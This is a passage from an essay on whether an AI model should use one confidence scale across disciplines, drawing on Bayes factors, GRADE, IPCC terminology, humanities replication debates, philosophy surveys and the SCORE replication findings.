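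| Bayes factor | Starting at 0.5 | Starting at 0.8 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 30 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 17 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 4 |
| 700 | 0.999 | 0.9996 | 0.1 |
| 1/4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 30 |
| 1/20 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 12 |

Two of these factors come from the ego depletion research. Dang and colleagues reported a Bayes factor above 700, which would outweigh almost any default. In *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, the data were 4 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was an effect of around 0.3 standard deviations, so the factor for the claim was 1/4. A factor of 1/4 doesn't shrink the gap between the defaults at all. The studies tested different claims, so an assistant has to work out which claim each factor is about before using it. If it just multiplied the two factors, it would get at least 175 and wrongly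 conclude that ego depletion is almost certainly real.

Even after evidence shifts the odds by a factor of 20, the default still has some effect. The assistant that started at 0.5 gives the claim a 4.8% chance of being false, about four times the other assistant's 1.2%. That difference hardly matters in a pub quiz, but it might when the claim is about a drug dose.

Supporters of disciplinary defaults mainly reply that most questions reach an assistant without this sort of evidence. A user might type one sentence about a finding and want an answer in seconds. If the assistant recalls nothing about the studies, its Bayes factor is 1 and its answer will be its starting confidence. If the only evidence is a single statistically significant paper, the factor may be much lower than 20. Under Ioannidis's formula, discussed earlier, a bias of 20% limits it to about 4, which would leave the two assistants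 at 0.80 and 0.94. To decide how much bias to assume, an assistant may have to consider the discipline.

This reply is strong for obscure findings but weaker for famous ones, whose replications a model has probably read about. An assistant that can search can also look for replications, although that takes time. Even a one-sentence question often contains clues, such as how surprising the claimed effect is, that people use to forecast which studies will replicate. But if the assistant knows only the discipline, applying a single standard across disciplines doesn't give it a better estimate.

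### Grading medical evidence

Medicine has a working system for rating claims one at a time. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. *Core GRADE 1* (2025), the first paper in a seven-part series in *The BMJ* on the essentials of the system, describes its use in systematic reviews, health technology assessments and clinical guidelines.

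The study design sets the starting level. Under *Core GRADE 4* (2025), randomised trials start at high certainty and non-randomised studies of treatments start at low. Reviewers can then lower the rating for five reasons:

- Risk of bias: poorly designed or poorly run studies contribute much of the evidence, especially if their results differ from those of the better studies.
- Inconsistency: the studies disagree, and differences between patients or treatments don't explain why.
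- Indirectness: the studies tested different patients, treatments or outcomes from the ones in question.
- Imprecision: the estimate is too uncertain. *Core GRADE 2* (2025) has reviewers choose a threshold, such as the smallest benefit that would matter to patients, and lower the rating if the 95% confidence interval crosses it.
- Publication bias: studies with unwelcome results may be missing. A set of small, industry-funded studies should raise suspicion.

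Reviewers can also raise the rating of well-run non-randomised studies if the effect is large. This is useful for the HPV vaccine because cervical cancer usually takes more than ten years to develop, so trials are poorly suited to measuring the vaccine's effect on it, and most of the evidence is non-randomised. But the effect is very large. People vaccinated by age 16 had about a fifth of the usual risk, with a confidence interval from 9% to 44%. Cochrane rated this evidence as moderate, one level above the low rating at which Core GRADE starts non-randomised studies. The vitamin E studies would also have started at low, and their much smaller effect would have been a poor reason to raise that rating.

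The same review rated the evidence on Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, as low certainty, and the evidence on vulval cancer as very low. These ratings all concern the same vaccines, so a single level of confidence for medicine, or even for vaccines, would have been wrong for some of them.

GRADE still has defaults, though, because it assigns a starting level based on a study's design before anyone looks closely at the study. That can be too generous to implausible treatments. A trial of a homeopathic remedy starts at the same level as a trial of an antibiotic, even though the antibiotic is far more likely to work. Under Ioannidis's formula, a significant result for the antibiotic would deserve much more trust.

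It's also unclear how well GRADE's starting levels would work outside medicine. *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers* (Wu, Yang and Uzzi, 2023) used machine learning to estimate how likely papers were to replicate. Its estimates were lower for experiments than for non-experimental studies, which looks like the reverse of GRADE's order. However, *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* found duplicate papers in the model's training data and showed that its predictions were also correlated with features such as writing style, so the estimates may be unreliable. Even if they're right, a link can replicate without being causal. Both of the 1993 studies found less heart disease among people who took vitamin E, but vitamin E probably wasn't the reason.

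### One vocabulary for climate science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has tried to use one scale across different disciplines. Its first working group covers the physical science, its second covers impacts and adaptation, and its third covers ways to reduce emissions, work that draws heavily on economics.

IPCC authors describe the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. They combine the two into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. If they can put a probability on a finding, they use fixed terms such as "likely" (at least 66%) and "extremely likely" (at least 95%). For example, in its fifth assessment (2013–2014), the IPCC called it extremely likely that humans had caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century.

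The working groups were slow to adopt the same terms. In the fourth assessment, in 2007, each group preferred different measures, and the third used only the words for evidence and agreement. According to Future Earth's *Medium confusion*, the fifth assessment was the first in which all three were supposed to use the terms the same way. Yet the second group seldom used the probability terms and relied more on evidence, agreement and confidence, a combination Future Earth sometimes found confusing.

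Researchers who later compared the reports found that the groups often used the confidence levels inconsistently, perhaps because their authors came from disciplines with different traditions. In interviews, authors described applying the terms in different ways and asked for clearer guidance. Usage also varied within physical science, where the first group used probability terms sometimes for the result of a conventional statistical method and sometimes for a degree of belief.

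Some uneven use is justified. If researchers can't put a probability on how farmers will adapt to drought, the second group is right to avoid the probability terms. The problem arises when "high confidence" requires stronger evidence in one report than in another, because readers will assume it means the same in both. The interviews suggest that this probably happened to some extent. An assistant has the advantage of being one judge instead of hundreds of authors. But it learned from text those authors and their colleagues wrote, so it may have picked up their different habits without anyone noticing.

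The IPCC is working on its seventh assessment and has scheduled an expert review of the first group's draft for August to October 2026 (IPCC, 2026). In January, researchers proposed using systematic reviews to set confidence ratings for studies of climate policies, which the other two groups cover, because current ratings often depend on expert judgment that others can't retrace. This would bring those ratings closer to GRADE.

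### Near-unanimous agreement as a standard

GRADE and the IPCC rely on experts who read the studies. In *What is future-proof science?* (2022), the philosopher Peter Vickers proposes a standard that doesn't require reading them. He considers a claim future-proof, meaning it will last as long as science does, if at least 95% of the relevant scientists would call it a scientific fact and their community is large, international and diverse. He says no claim meeting these conditions has ever been overturned.

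This standard is the same for every science, but it deliberately relies only on what scientists think of a claim, not on the evidence for it. That suits a user or an assistant that can't evaluate the studies. Vickers's examples of claims that meet the standard are that humans evolved from fish and that the Milky Way is a spiral galaxy. He doesn't yet include the theory that an asteroid impact killed the dinosaurs, although he thinks it's moving toward meeting the standard.

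*Second Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science* explains why the alternative of trusting theories that successfully predict something new doesn't identify lasting claims very well. A successful prediction shows at most that a theory is partly true, and scientists may learn only later which parts the prediction depended on.

The perfect record is hard to check. In 1930 most geologists wrongly rejected the idea that continents move, but nobody surveyed them. A defender of the record can say that more than 5% dissented, or that the community wasn't diverse enough. Both answers may be correct, but the record is much less impressive if defenders can decide after the fact that an overturned claim never qualified.

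Surveys of living scientists have problems too. Coda Story describes a trial survey in which Vickers asked academics whether grass is green. Some said that colour is an objective property of grass, while others said that grass only reflects light of certain wavelengths. The answers were almost useless for measuring agreement, although the high response rate encouraged him to try simpler questions. If scientists interpret the same question differently, whether a claim reaches a 95% threshold will depend a lot on the wording.

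The standard also leaves most questions unanswered, because few recent findings come close to 95% agreement. It doesn't help an assistant decide whether to be 40% or 80% confident in a new result in economics or psychology, and default confidence matters most in that range. An assistant also usually has no survey to consult, so it has to infer agreement from what people write. That could mislead it, because scientists rarely argue for what they all accept, while the few who disagree may write about it constantly.

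## The case that disciplines cannot share one scale

Vickers's standard depends on whether scientists call a claim a fact. That's a reasonable question about asteroids and dinosaurs but an odd one about *Hamlet*. Critics can agree that an essay on the play is excellent without thinking it gives the one true reading, and most would be disappointed if everybody read the play the same way. People who reject a single scale think that ranking disciplines by confidence is a mistake whatever numbers are used, because it treats physicists, historians and critics as if they were all trying to produce the same thing and some were better at it.

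The argument that disciplines cannot share one scale works better for kinds of claim than for whole disciplines. Scholars in the humanities can make at least four kinds of claim about a single Elizabethan play: documentary facts, causal explanations, interpretations, and philosophical or moral arguments.

### From a manuscript to a moral argument

*Sir Thomas More* survives in one manuscript, now in the British Library. Several people wrote and revised it, and most scholars think three of its pages are in Shakespeare's handwriting. In those pages More, then a London official, faces a crowd rioting against foreigners and talks them into giving up.

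Scholars have dated the three pages to various years between the early 1590s and about 1604. The claim that they are "70% likely to date from before 1600" has a clear meaning, because they either do or don't, even if nobody ever finds out. A probability that Shakespeare wrote them is meaningful for the same reason. The evidence on authorship includes odd spellings, such as "scilens" for "silence", which also appears in an early edition of one of his plays, and comparisons with his surviving signatures.

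For some documentary facts, the probability comes from counting cases. *A replication study in dendrochronology* (Domínguez-Delmás, 2025) re-examined the oak panel of a Rembrandt portrait in Nuremberg. The panel's last ring grew in 1606 and was probably the tree's last ring of heartwood, the older inner wood. About 90% of Polish oaks have between 9 and 24 rings of younger wood outside the heartwood, so there is a 90% probability that the tree was felled between 1615 and 1630. A physicist would accept this as an ordinary base rate.

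Other numbers only record how sure people feel. According to VU Amsterdam's *Original works by Rembrandt and Rubens* (2026), a group of experts agreed that Rubens had painted part of an altarpiece in Antwerp, with an average certainty of 93.8%. The claim is clear, but testing whether experts who feel that certain are right 94% of the time would require many attributions with known answers.

Probabilities are harder to interpret when historians explain why something happened. Edmund Tilney, who licensed plays for the crown, wrote on the manuscript of one play that the players should leave out its riot scene entirely. Perhaps he feared it would set off real riots, since Londoners were threatening foreigners in the early 1590s. He may also have disliked any scene of rebellion. Both explanations could be true, so their probabilities don't have to add to 100%. If a historian says it is 70% likely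 that Tilney cut the scene because he feared riots, the claim is clearer if the historian explains what "because" means, for example that Tilney would have passed the scene in a calmer year. Nobody can observe that calmer year, although his treatment of other plays is some evidence.

Doubts about documents also limit how confident we can be in explanations that depend on them. If there's only a 60% chance that the play dates from the early 1590s, an explanation that requires that date can't be more than 60% likely.

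What does More's speech mean? He asks the rioters to picture the foreigners trudging to the ports with babies on their backs, and then to imagine being exiles themselves. He also tells them that the king is God's deputy, so rioting is a rebellion against God. A reader can take the speech as a plea for refugees or as a defence of royal power that uses refugees to make its point. Saying that the first reading is "70% likely to be true" could mean at least three things:

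- There is a 70% chance that Shakespeare intended it. This is a factual claim about a dead man's mind.
- 70% of good critics would accept it. This is a claim about critics.
- It accounts for the words of the scene fairly well. In that case 70% is a mark out of 100, like a grade.

Grades don't behave like probabilities. A critic could give both readings 80 and think the best production would play them against each other. If only one reading could be true, probabilities of 80% for each would add up to an impossible 160%. Some readings are still plainly wrong, such as the view that More is urging the rioters on, which his words rule out. An assistant can therefore be very confident in rejecting some readings even if it has no probability to assign to the others.

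Suppose a user asks whether people who would want shelter if they were exiled owe it to foreigners in their own country. Many philosophers think a moral claim can be true or false, much like a claim about a date. Others think it expresses an attitude, in which case "70% likely to be true" has no straightforward meaning. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers polled 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. About 69% accepted or leaned toward the first view and 21% toward the second.

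An assistant can be more confident about whether a moral conclusion follows from its premises than about whether the conclusion is true. If an argument needs three independent premises, each 90% likely, the chance that all of them hold is 73%.

A single default for history or literature would have to cover tree rings, censors' motives and readings of speeches. That is a good objection to ranking whole disciplines, but it doesn't separate the humanities from the sciences. Physicists also have to interpret quantum mechanics, and when Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers which interpretation they favoured, no interpretation got more than 22%.

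### The dispute over replication

The objection that disciplines cannot share one scale would be much weaker if replication rates measured the reliability of the humanities as well as the sciences. In *Replication in Humanities Just as Desirable as in Sciences* (2018), the philosopher Rik Peels and the methodologist Lex Bouter argued that scholars in the humanities should replicate each other's work too, because much of it is empirical. Historians and archaeologists collect evidence and draw conclusions from it, so others can collect evidence on the same question and check whether the conclusions hold. Peels and Bouter wanted funders to require that studies be replicable, and journals to publish replications whatever the result. They exempted purely theoretical work, such as much of metaphysics.

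In *Beyond replicability in the humanities* (*Nature*, 2018), Sarah de Rijcke and Bart Penders, two scholars of research practice, argued that the humanities pursue meaning as well as truth. After confirming that Van Gogh painted *Sunset at Montmajour*, for example, scholars still have to work out what the painting meant in its time and what it reveals about him. Several answers can be valid together, and scholars learn from the contrast between them, so de Rijcke and Penders concluded that replication is a poor test of quality in the humanities.

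Penders and de Rijcke developed this reply with the philosopher J. Britt Holbrook in *The humanities do not need a replication drive*, where they considered whether replication is possible and whether it is desirable. On whether it is possible, they drew on the philosopher Sabina Leonelli, who distinguishes at least six ways of doing empirical research. A historian's sources may be unique or perishable, so whether anyone can replicate the work depends partly on luck. Leonelli argues that we should expect two observers to produce different data in participant observation, where researchers join the group they study.

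Holbrook and colleagues argued that some fields benefit from having many competing readings, and that replication would be "disastrous" there. They also warned that if funders required replicability, most sound humanities research would lose its funding. In *Rinse and repeat* (2019), they added that replication has limits in every field, but that in parts of the humanities these limits are severe enough to undermine it as a measure of research.

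The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Holbrook and colleagues accept that replication would help in some empirical fields, but complain that Peels and Bouter took all their examples from those fields. They seem right that a critic who reads More's speech differently hasn't refuted anybody. But Peels and his collaborators have since fairly replied that hardly any scholar thinks all interpretations are equally plausible. Re-examining the evidence can show that a reading doesn't fit it, even if it can't show that only one reading is good.

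For an assistant, the dispute mostly affects how to interpret a missing reliability statistic. Literary criticism has no replication rate. An assistant that took this as a sign of low reliability would be treating the field's work as if it had failed to replicate, when it has never been tested that way.

### The first replications in art and history

According to *Replication and Computational Literary Studies* (2020), the Dutch Research Council was the first agency to fund a programme for replication studies, and it opened the programme to the humanities in 2019, after the exchange in *Nature*. Researchers have since tried a few replications.

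One of them concerned two almost identical portraits of the young Rembrandt, one in Nuremberg and the other at the Mauritshuis in The Hague. A study in 1998–99 concluded that Rembrandt painted the Nuremberg portrait and that the other was a copy. According to the Mauritshuis' *Rembrandt?*, the first clue was a preparatory sketch under the paint of the museum's version, because paintings known to be Rembrandt's don't have such sketches. In *The attribution of two portraits of Rembrandt revisited*, Rulkens, Peels and colleagues (2025) first repeated the study as closely as possible. They then repeated it with newer technical methods and brought experts together in front of both paintings, using a fixed procedure to keep group dynamics from biasing them. Both attempts supported the original conclusions.

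Domínguez-Delmás's tree-ring work was part of this project. She confirmed the original dates, and also that the Nuremberg panel came from the same tree as a panel in Amsterdam. But the earlier measurements of the Nuremberg panel seem to have included one ring too many in one place and one too few in another. These mistakes cancelled out, so the date was still right, and a replication that recorded only success or failure would have hidden them.

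Nobody yet knows who painted the copy. Gordenker and Noble (2013) noted that scientific analysis had greatly improved knowledge of Rembrandt's materials and methods but rarely gave conclusive results about attribution. The question has a definite answer, but art historians may never find it.

The attempt in history was messier. In *Science and Religion* (1991), the historian John Hedley Brooke questioned the Merton thesis, which holds that Puritan values encouraged the growth of science in seventeenth-century England. A team that included Peels went back to Brooke's sources and added newer ones. Like Brooke, they found no good case for an exclusive link between Puritanism and science, but they thought some of the sources fitted Merton's thesis better than Brooke had allowed.

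Some of the disagreement was about counting. In a sample of 162 early fellows of the Royal Society, England's main scientific body, 85 had sided with the king in the civil war and only 38 with Parliament, the side most Puritans supported. These totals seem to count against Merton, but five of the ten most active fellows had backed Parliament. The team also decided that the royalist Thomas Sprat, whom Brooke had cited, was poor evidence for Merton because he was writing propaganda for the Society.

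In this replication attempt, the team agreed with Brooke's overall conclusion, rejected one piece of evidence and found several sources that supported two readings about equally well. A replication rate requires scoring each attempt as a success or a failure, and either score would be arbitrary here.

A companion study, *Jewish responses to Copernican thought*, examined whether Brooke's approach also works outside Christianity. Its preliminary conclusion supports his view that theology alone didn't determine how religious communities responded to the new astronomy.

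Brooke wrote that he was sceptical at first about having his work replicated, partly because historians tend to see good history as a craft and partly because his method had developed through stages he never wrote down. He came to find the replication valuable because it drew his attention to two omissions, including the Puritans of New England. But he said it "reminded" him of gaps, because book reviewers had pointed some out when the book first appeared, so historians already had a way of catching such omissions.

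These projects show that replication is possible in parts of the humanities, and Holbrook himself sat on the advisory board for the history studies. But advocates of replication ran the projects, and chose Brooke's book partly because it had clear hypotheses, an unusually full account of its sources and a living author willing to help. An assistant can't estimate how often historians are right from a few studies picked for being easy to replicate.

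### Agreement as a substitute

Perhaps an assistant could use agreement among experts where it has no replication rates. Philosophy is a good test because philosophers have surveyed each other in detail. Bourget and Chalmers asked 100 questions in 2020. Some of the results are below, as the share of respondents who accepted or leaned toward each answer.

| Question | Most popular answer | Main rival |
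|---|---|---|
| Is there a world outside our minds that we can know about? | Yes (80%) | No, reality is mental (7%) |
| Is there a god? | No (67%) | Yes (19%) |
| Is free will compatible with determinism? | Yes (59%) | No, but we have free will (19%) |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes (52%) | No (32%) |
| What is central to ethics? | Character (37%) | Duties (32%) |

Only 23% of the philosophers invited completed the survey, so the shares are approximate. Still, almost no answer came near the 95% agreement that Vickers requires, and the only one to reach it was that adult humans are conscious.

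Philosophers are not converging quickly either. Among those who took both this survey and an earlier one in 2009, support for most answers shifted by less than two percentage points. *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (Chalmers, 2014) compares philosophy with mathematics over a longer period. By Chalmers's count, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of the 23 major problems David Hilbert listed in 1900 and partly solved another seven. Philosophers have reached universal agreement on none of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*.

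Philosophers can be good at their jobs and still disagree about the big questions, because disagreement is part of what makes a question count as big. Any list of philosophy's current big questions will therefore be full of disagreement. Philosophy also loses some of its successes. Physics, psychology, economics and linguistics all used to belong to it, and they became separate disciplines once people in those subjects found ways to settle questions. Judging philosophy only by the questions it still has leaves those successes out.

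Chalmers doesn't think this explains everything. He avoids the first problem by comparing the questions that were big at the start of a period, and he doubts that the subjects that left philosophy took enough of the big questions with them to close the gap. He also quotes the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, who admits that the frontier of particle physics is full of disagreement too, but says physics has a large body of settled theory behind it. Van Inwagen writes, "The cutting edge of philosophy, however, is pretty much the whole of it." In Cole's terms, this would mean that philosophy is nearly all frontier and has almost no core.

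An assistant shouldn't be very confident that the mind is physical, whether philosophy's big questions are very hard or philosophers are bad at their work. But which explanation is right affects how far the assistant should trust everything else philosophers produce. If the big questions are just very hard, it has no reason to distrust a philosopher who points out a hidden assumption or shows that an argument fails. Daily Nous' *In Which Areas of Philosophy Should We Expect Faster Progress?* (2023) compares this kind of work to the preparation needed before a house's walls go up.

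Agreement on these smaller points is also patchier than philosophers tend to assume. Chalmers's example of a point on which they have largely converged is that knowledge isn't simply justified true belief. In the 2020 survey, 24% of those who answered accepted or leaned toward the view that it is. (Experimental philosophers, who test people's intuitions, are a separate case, because others can rerun their studies.)

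Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, raises a deeper problem with using agreement by asking when it is a sign of truth at all. She starts from Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. If 101 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 voters, it will be right more than 99% of the time. But if each voter has only a 45% chance of being right, a majority of 101 will be right just 16% of the time, and adding voters lowers that chance further.

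Smith argues that, for many philosophical questions, nobody has good reason to think philosophers are more likely than not to be right. People tend to judge evidence in favour of what they already believe, and intelligence doesn't prevent this. She thinks other disciplines can limit the effects of this bias better than philosophy can. Some philosophical questions may be unaffected, but it's hard to know which.

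If she's right, an assistant can't turn a survey into a probability. Atheism isn't 67% likely to be true just because 67% of philosophers are atheists. Depending on how competent and independent the respondents are, the survey result could be strong evidence for atheism, no evidence, or even evidence against it. An assistant can still report the 67% as a fact about philosophers, which is useful to anyone who wants to know which views they take seriously.

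### Interviews and fieldwork

Qualitative research in the social sciences, such as long interviews or a year spent living with the people under study, poses a similar problem. The large replication projects exclude it because they test statistical claims. A replication rate for sociology therefore covers only quantitative sociology, and an assistant that applied it to an ethnography would be using the wrong reference class.

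Qualitative researchers have their own ways of being careful. The Research Data Alliance's *RDA talk MORPHSS NTROs and research evaluation* (2026) gives the example of reflexivity, in which researchers examine how their own background and methods affected what they saw and heard. The talk adds that open-science badges don't reward researchers for describing their own position or for designing a study with the community it concerns. Someone who counted badges would therefore underestimate the precautions these researchers had taken.

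Qualitative studies make several kinds of claim. Suppose a sociologist interviews 30 nurses who quit. "Twelve of them mentioned night shifts" is a fact that anyone with the transcripts can check. "They experienced leaving as a betrayal of their colleagues" is an interpretation, and another good interviewer might reach a different one. "Night shifts drive nurses out of the profession" is a causal claim about nurses in general. Interviews with 30 nurses who left can't establish it, because nurses who stayed may hate night shifts just as much.

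### Naming the kind of claim

An assistant could say what kind of claim it is making and what scholars in the field would accept as support, instead of giving every answer a level of confidence. If a user asks who wrote the riot scene, it could say that most scholars credit Shakespeare, based on handwriting, spelling and style. If the user asks what More's speech means, it could set out both readings and point to the lines that support each, without implying that one will eventually be proved right. This would lose little in ordinary conversation, where OpenAI already wants its assistant to use words instead of percentages.

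One worry is that separate scales shelter weak work. A psychologist whose famous finding fails to replicate is harshly criticized in public. Why should a historian or critic be excused because their subject is "interpretive"?

Identifying what kind of claim someone is making can make it easier to criticise. The historian Eric Hobsbawm popularised the false but often repeated claim that the British government sent more troops against the Luddites, the workers who smashed textile machines, in 1812 than it had sent to fight Napoleon's forces in the Peninsular War in 1808. An assistant that treated history as a matter of interpretation might let this pass. If it asked what kind of claim this was, it would see that it compares two troop numbers, which somebody can look up.

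The worry is more serious when a field's own standards are low. If an assistant explained every discipline without judging it, as Claude may do with tarot, it could truthfully say "scholars in this field accept it" about a lot of nonsense. So the assistant also has to say what would count against a claim. For example, More's words count against some readings of his speech, and Sprat's motives count against using him as a witness. If a theory's supporters would accept nothing as evidence against it, the assistant should tell the user.

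Scholars can also change the kind of claim they make when challenged. An author might write that Puritanism drove the rise of English science, then defend this as merely one way of reading the period. The assistant should judge the original claim.

The proposal fails when people use interpretive research to make decisions. Suppose a hospital manager has the interviews with nurses and an economist's statistical study, and wants to know whether fewer night shifts would keep staff from leaving. The two studies may have had different aims, but the manager is asking for a prediction that will turn out right or wrong. To answer, the assistant has to weigh both studies on the same scale.

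## How much measured reliability differs between disciplines

Nobody has measured a replication rate for interviews like those with the nurses. Researchers have measured quite a few replication rates for statistical claims, so it's possible to check whether disciplines differ in reliability as much as they do in reputation. The measured differences among the social sciences are small, and the ranking of disciplines changes with the measure. Almost nobody has made a like-for-like comparison of more distant disciplines, such as physics and psychology.

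### One protocol for six social sciences

For years, researchers could compare disciplines only by using separate projects with different methods. The SCORE programme (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) applied one protocol to six disciplines, with funding from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers took part and drew claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018.

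*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports SCORE's attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. All were quantitative claims of a positive result. The replication teams used the original materials where they could, and other researchers reviewed their plans in advance. The samples were large enough that the median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as big as the original. A replication succeeded if it found a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original.

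By that criterion, 49.3% of papers replicated, 40.4% showed no significant effect, and 9.7% showed a significant effect with the opposite pattern. Where teams tested several claims from one paper, each claim counted as a fraction of that paper. Counting every claim equally raises the replication rate to 55.1%.

The effects also shrank, from a median correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one variable that is associated with variation in the other, so the typical effect went from accounting for about 6% of the variation to about 1%.

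| Discipline | Papers | Replicated | Median correlation, original | Median correlation, replication | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 13 | 63.1% | 0.15 | 0.11 | 27% |
| Political science | 15 | 52.0% | 0.16 | 0.05 | 69% |
| Sociology | 18 | 51.1% | 0.10 | 0.03 | 70% |
| Psychology | 58 | 49.0% | 0.29 | 0.11 | 62% |
| Business | 36 | 47.2% | 0.24 | 0.10 | 58% |
| Economics | 24 | 42.5% | 0.28 | 0.13 | 54% |

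Education had the highest replication rate and economics the lowest, but the differences between disciplines are not statistically significant (P = 0.76). If all six disciplines had the same true rate, chance would produce differences at least this large about three times in four. Counting by claim gives a wider range of rates, 45.5% to 71.4%, but the differences still aren't significant (P = 0.13). The rates for single disciplines are very uncertain. Abatayo and colleagues, who combine SCORE's measures in *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, give a 95% interval of 32% to 86% for education and 28% to 64% for economics.

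This doesn't prove that the disciplines are equally reliable. A project would need nearly 400 papers in each of two disciplines to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between 45% and 55%. SCORE had at most 58 in any discipline, so it could easily have missed a ten-point gap. It would very likely have detected a gap as large as the one between 95% and 50%, the invented rates for physics and social psychology used earlier.

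The six rates in the table vary less than chance alone would usually make them vary, so the best estimate for each discipline is close to the overall rate of 49%. Using the individual rates as an assistant's default confidence, with 63% for education and 43% for economics, would therefore be a mistake.

Another problem with the sample is that, although SCORE drew its 1,500 eligible papers at random, which ones were replicated depended on cost and on who volunteered. Psychology supplied about 25% of the eligible papers and 35% of the completed replications. Teams completed replications of 13 of the 172 eligible education papers. Nobody knows whether studies that are expensive to repeat hold up better or worse than cheap ones.

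Large samples may also explain some of education's lead. In *Evaluation of replication success*, a reanalysis of SCORE's data, van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) report a median replication sample of about 11,300 in education and 540 in psychology. A true correlation of 0.11 would reach significance almost every time in the larger sample, but only about 73% of the time in the smaller one. Two disciplines could therefore study real effects of the same size and still get different replication rates.

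### The criterion matters more than the discipline

The median original study in SCORE found a correlation of 0.25 in a sample of 206, and the median replication found 0.10 in a sample of 545. If these were a single pair of studies, would the finding have replicated?

The new correlation is significant and in the same direction as the original, so the finding would count as replicated by SCORE's main criterion. It would fail a second criterion, because the original correlation of 0.25 lies outside the replication's 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.18. A third criterion pools the two studies, and the finding would pass because the combined correlation is about 0.14 and clearly significant.

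SCORE applied 13 criteria for replication success to its papers. The success rate was 28.6% when the original effect had to fall inside the replication's confidence interval, and 74.8% when researchers pooled the original study and the replication. These rates differ by 46 percentage points, more than twice the 21-point gap between education and economics.

Both extremes are poor criteria. A large replication has a narrow confidence interval, which will often exclude an original result that was only somewhat exaggerated. Pooling is too lenient because it includes the original study in the evidence used to test it. Van Aert and colleagues calculated that pooling can give a significant result up to 73% of the time when there is no effect. So the range of sensible answers is narrower than 28.6% to 74.8%.

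Even the better criteria work poorly when effects are small. Van Aert and colleagues found that if the true correlation is 0.1, methods that compare the two studies' conclusions need a replication sample of about 2,200 to work well. They conclude that one original study and one replication often don't contain enough information to tell whether a finding replicated.

Their reanalysis also changes the order of the disciplines. They counted claims instead of papers, left out claims whose results couldn't be converted to correlations, and recorded whether the replication was significant in either direction. By this measure, economics rises from last to third at 63%, behind education (93%) and political science (69%), and sociology drops to last at 41%. When they combined each original result with its replication and corrected for bias in the original, economics had the largest average effect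 of the six disciplines.

Ranking the disciplines by the drop in effect size in the table above gives yet another order. Political science has the second-highest replication rate, but its median effect shrank by 69%. Economics has the lowest replication rate but kept more of its original effect than any other discipline except education.

### Checking the same data again

SCORE also ran two cheaper kinds of check on the original data, and disciplines ranked differently there too.

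In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) looked for the data behind 600 papers and could get it from their authors for only about a quarter. They obtained data for 54% of the papers in political science, 39% in economics and 3% in education.

Where analysts could attempt a reproduction, 54% of papers reproduced precisely and 74% at least approximately, according to the Center for Open Science. "Approximately" meant within 15% of the published effect or within 0.05 of the published p-value. Economics and political science had the highest published rates of precise reproduction, at 72% and 66%, according to the political scientist Saunders in *Half the Building Is Still Standing*. The combined rate for the other four disciplines was 38% in the accepted manuscript by Miske and colleagues, whose figures are slightly lower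 than the published ones.

Economics did very well on reproducibility but worst on replication when replication was counted by paper. Education did the reverse. Abatayo and colleagues put its reproducibility at 25%, the lowest of the six disciplines, although analysts had completed reproductions for only nine education papers.

The most likely explanation is journal policy rather than subject matter. In 2018, 78% of the economics and political science journals in the sample required authors to share data or code, or checked results before publication. Only 7% of the journals in other disciplines did any of this. About 70% of papers in journals that required data sharing reproduced precisely, compared with 40% in journals with no such policy. Miske and colleagues treat this pattern as suggestive because they looked for it after the fact.

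These policies also vary within disciplines. Authors shared data for 69% of papers in political science proper but 5% in public administration, which SCORE counted as political science. The figure was 51% in economics and 10% in finance. An assistant that relied on the discipline's average would be far off for both parts.

The journals have also changed since then. By mid-2025, 43% of those outside economics and political science had at least one of the policies. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026) checked newer papers from journals that require data and code sharing and found that more than 85% of the claims were reproducible. The 2009–2018 figures may therefore be a poor guide to new papers.

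SCORE's other check was robustness, meaning whether a result holds under a different but reasonable analysis of the same data. Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues tested this in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) by giving the data from 100 studies to 457 analysts. At least five analysts worked independently on each study, using the methods they thought best. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect.

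Only three disciplines had enough studies to compare. The reanalyses agreed with the original conclusion 82% of the time in psychology, 77% in economics and 69% in political science. Aczel and colleagues don't consider these differences large. Saunders writes that economics and political science also led on robustness, but these figures put psychology first. Agreement was 82% for experiments and 69% for observational studies, the same gap as between psychology and political science. Psychology may have come first only because psychologists run so many experiments.

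These measures are only weakly related. Across SCORE's claims, Abatayo and colleagues found correlations of 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23 between the three pairs of measures. If some disciplines were just more careful than others, the measures should rise and fall together. One of these correlations is probably distorted, because SCORE chose studies for the robustness test partly on whether they had reproduced. But no discipline was consistently ahead, and a single reliability score for each would leave out most of what SCORE found.

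### Earlier replication projects

Before SCORE, separate teams had tested findings in psychology, laboratory economics, experimental philosophy and preclinical cancer biology, which studies cells and animals before any trial in patients.

| Project | What the team repeated | Success rate | Size of effects in replications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (2015) | 100 studies from three journals | 36% | About half the original |
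| Laboratory economics (2016) | 18 experiments from two journals | 61% | About two-thirds of the original |
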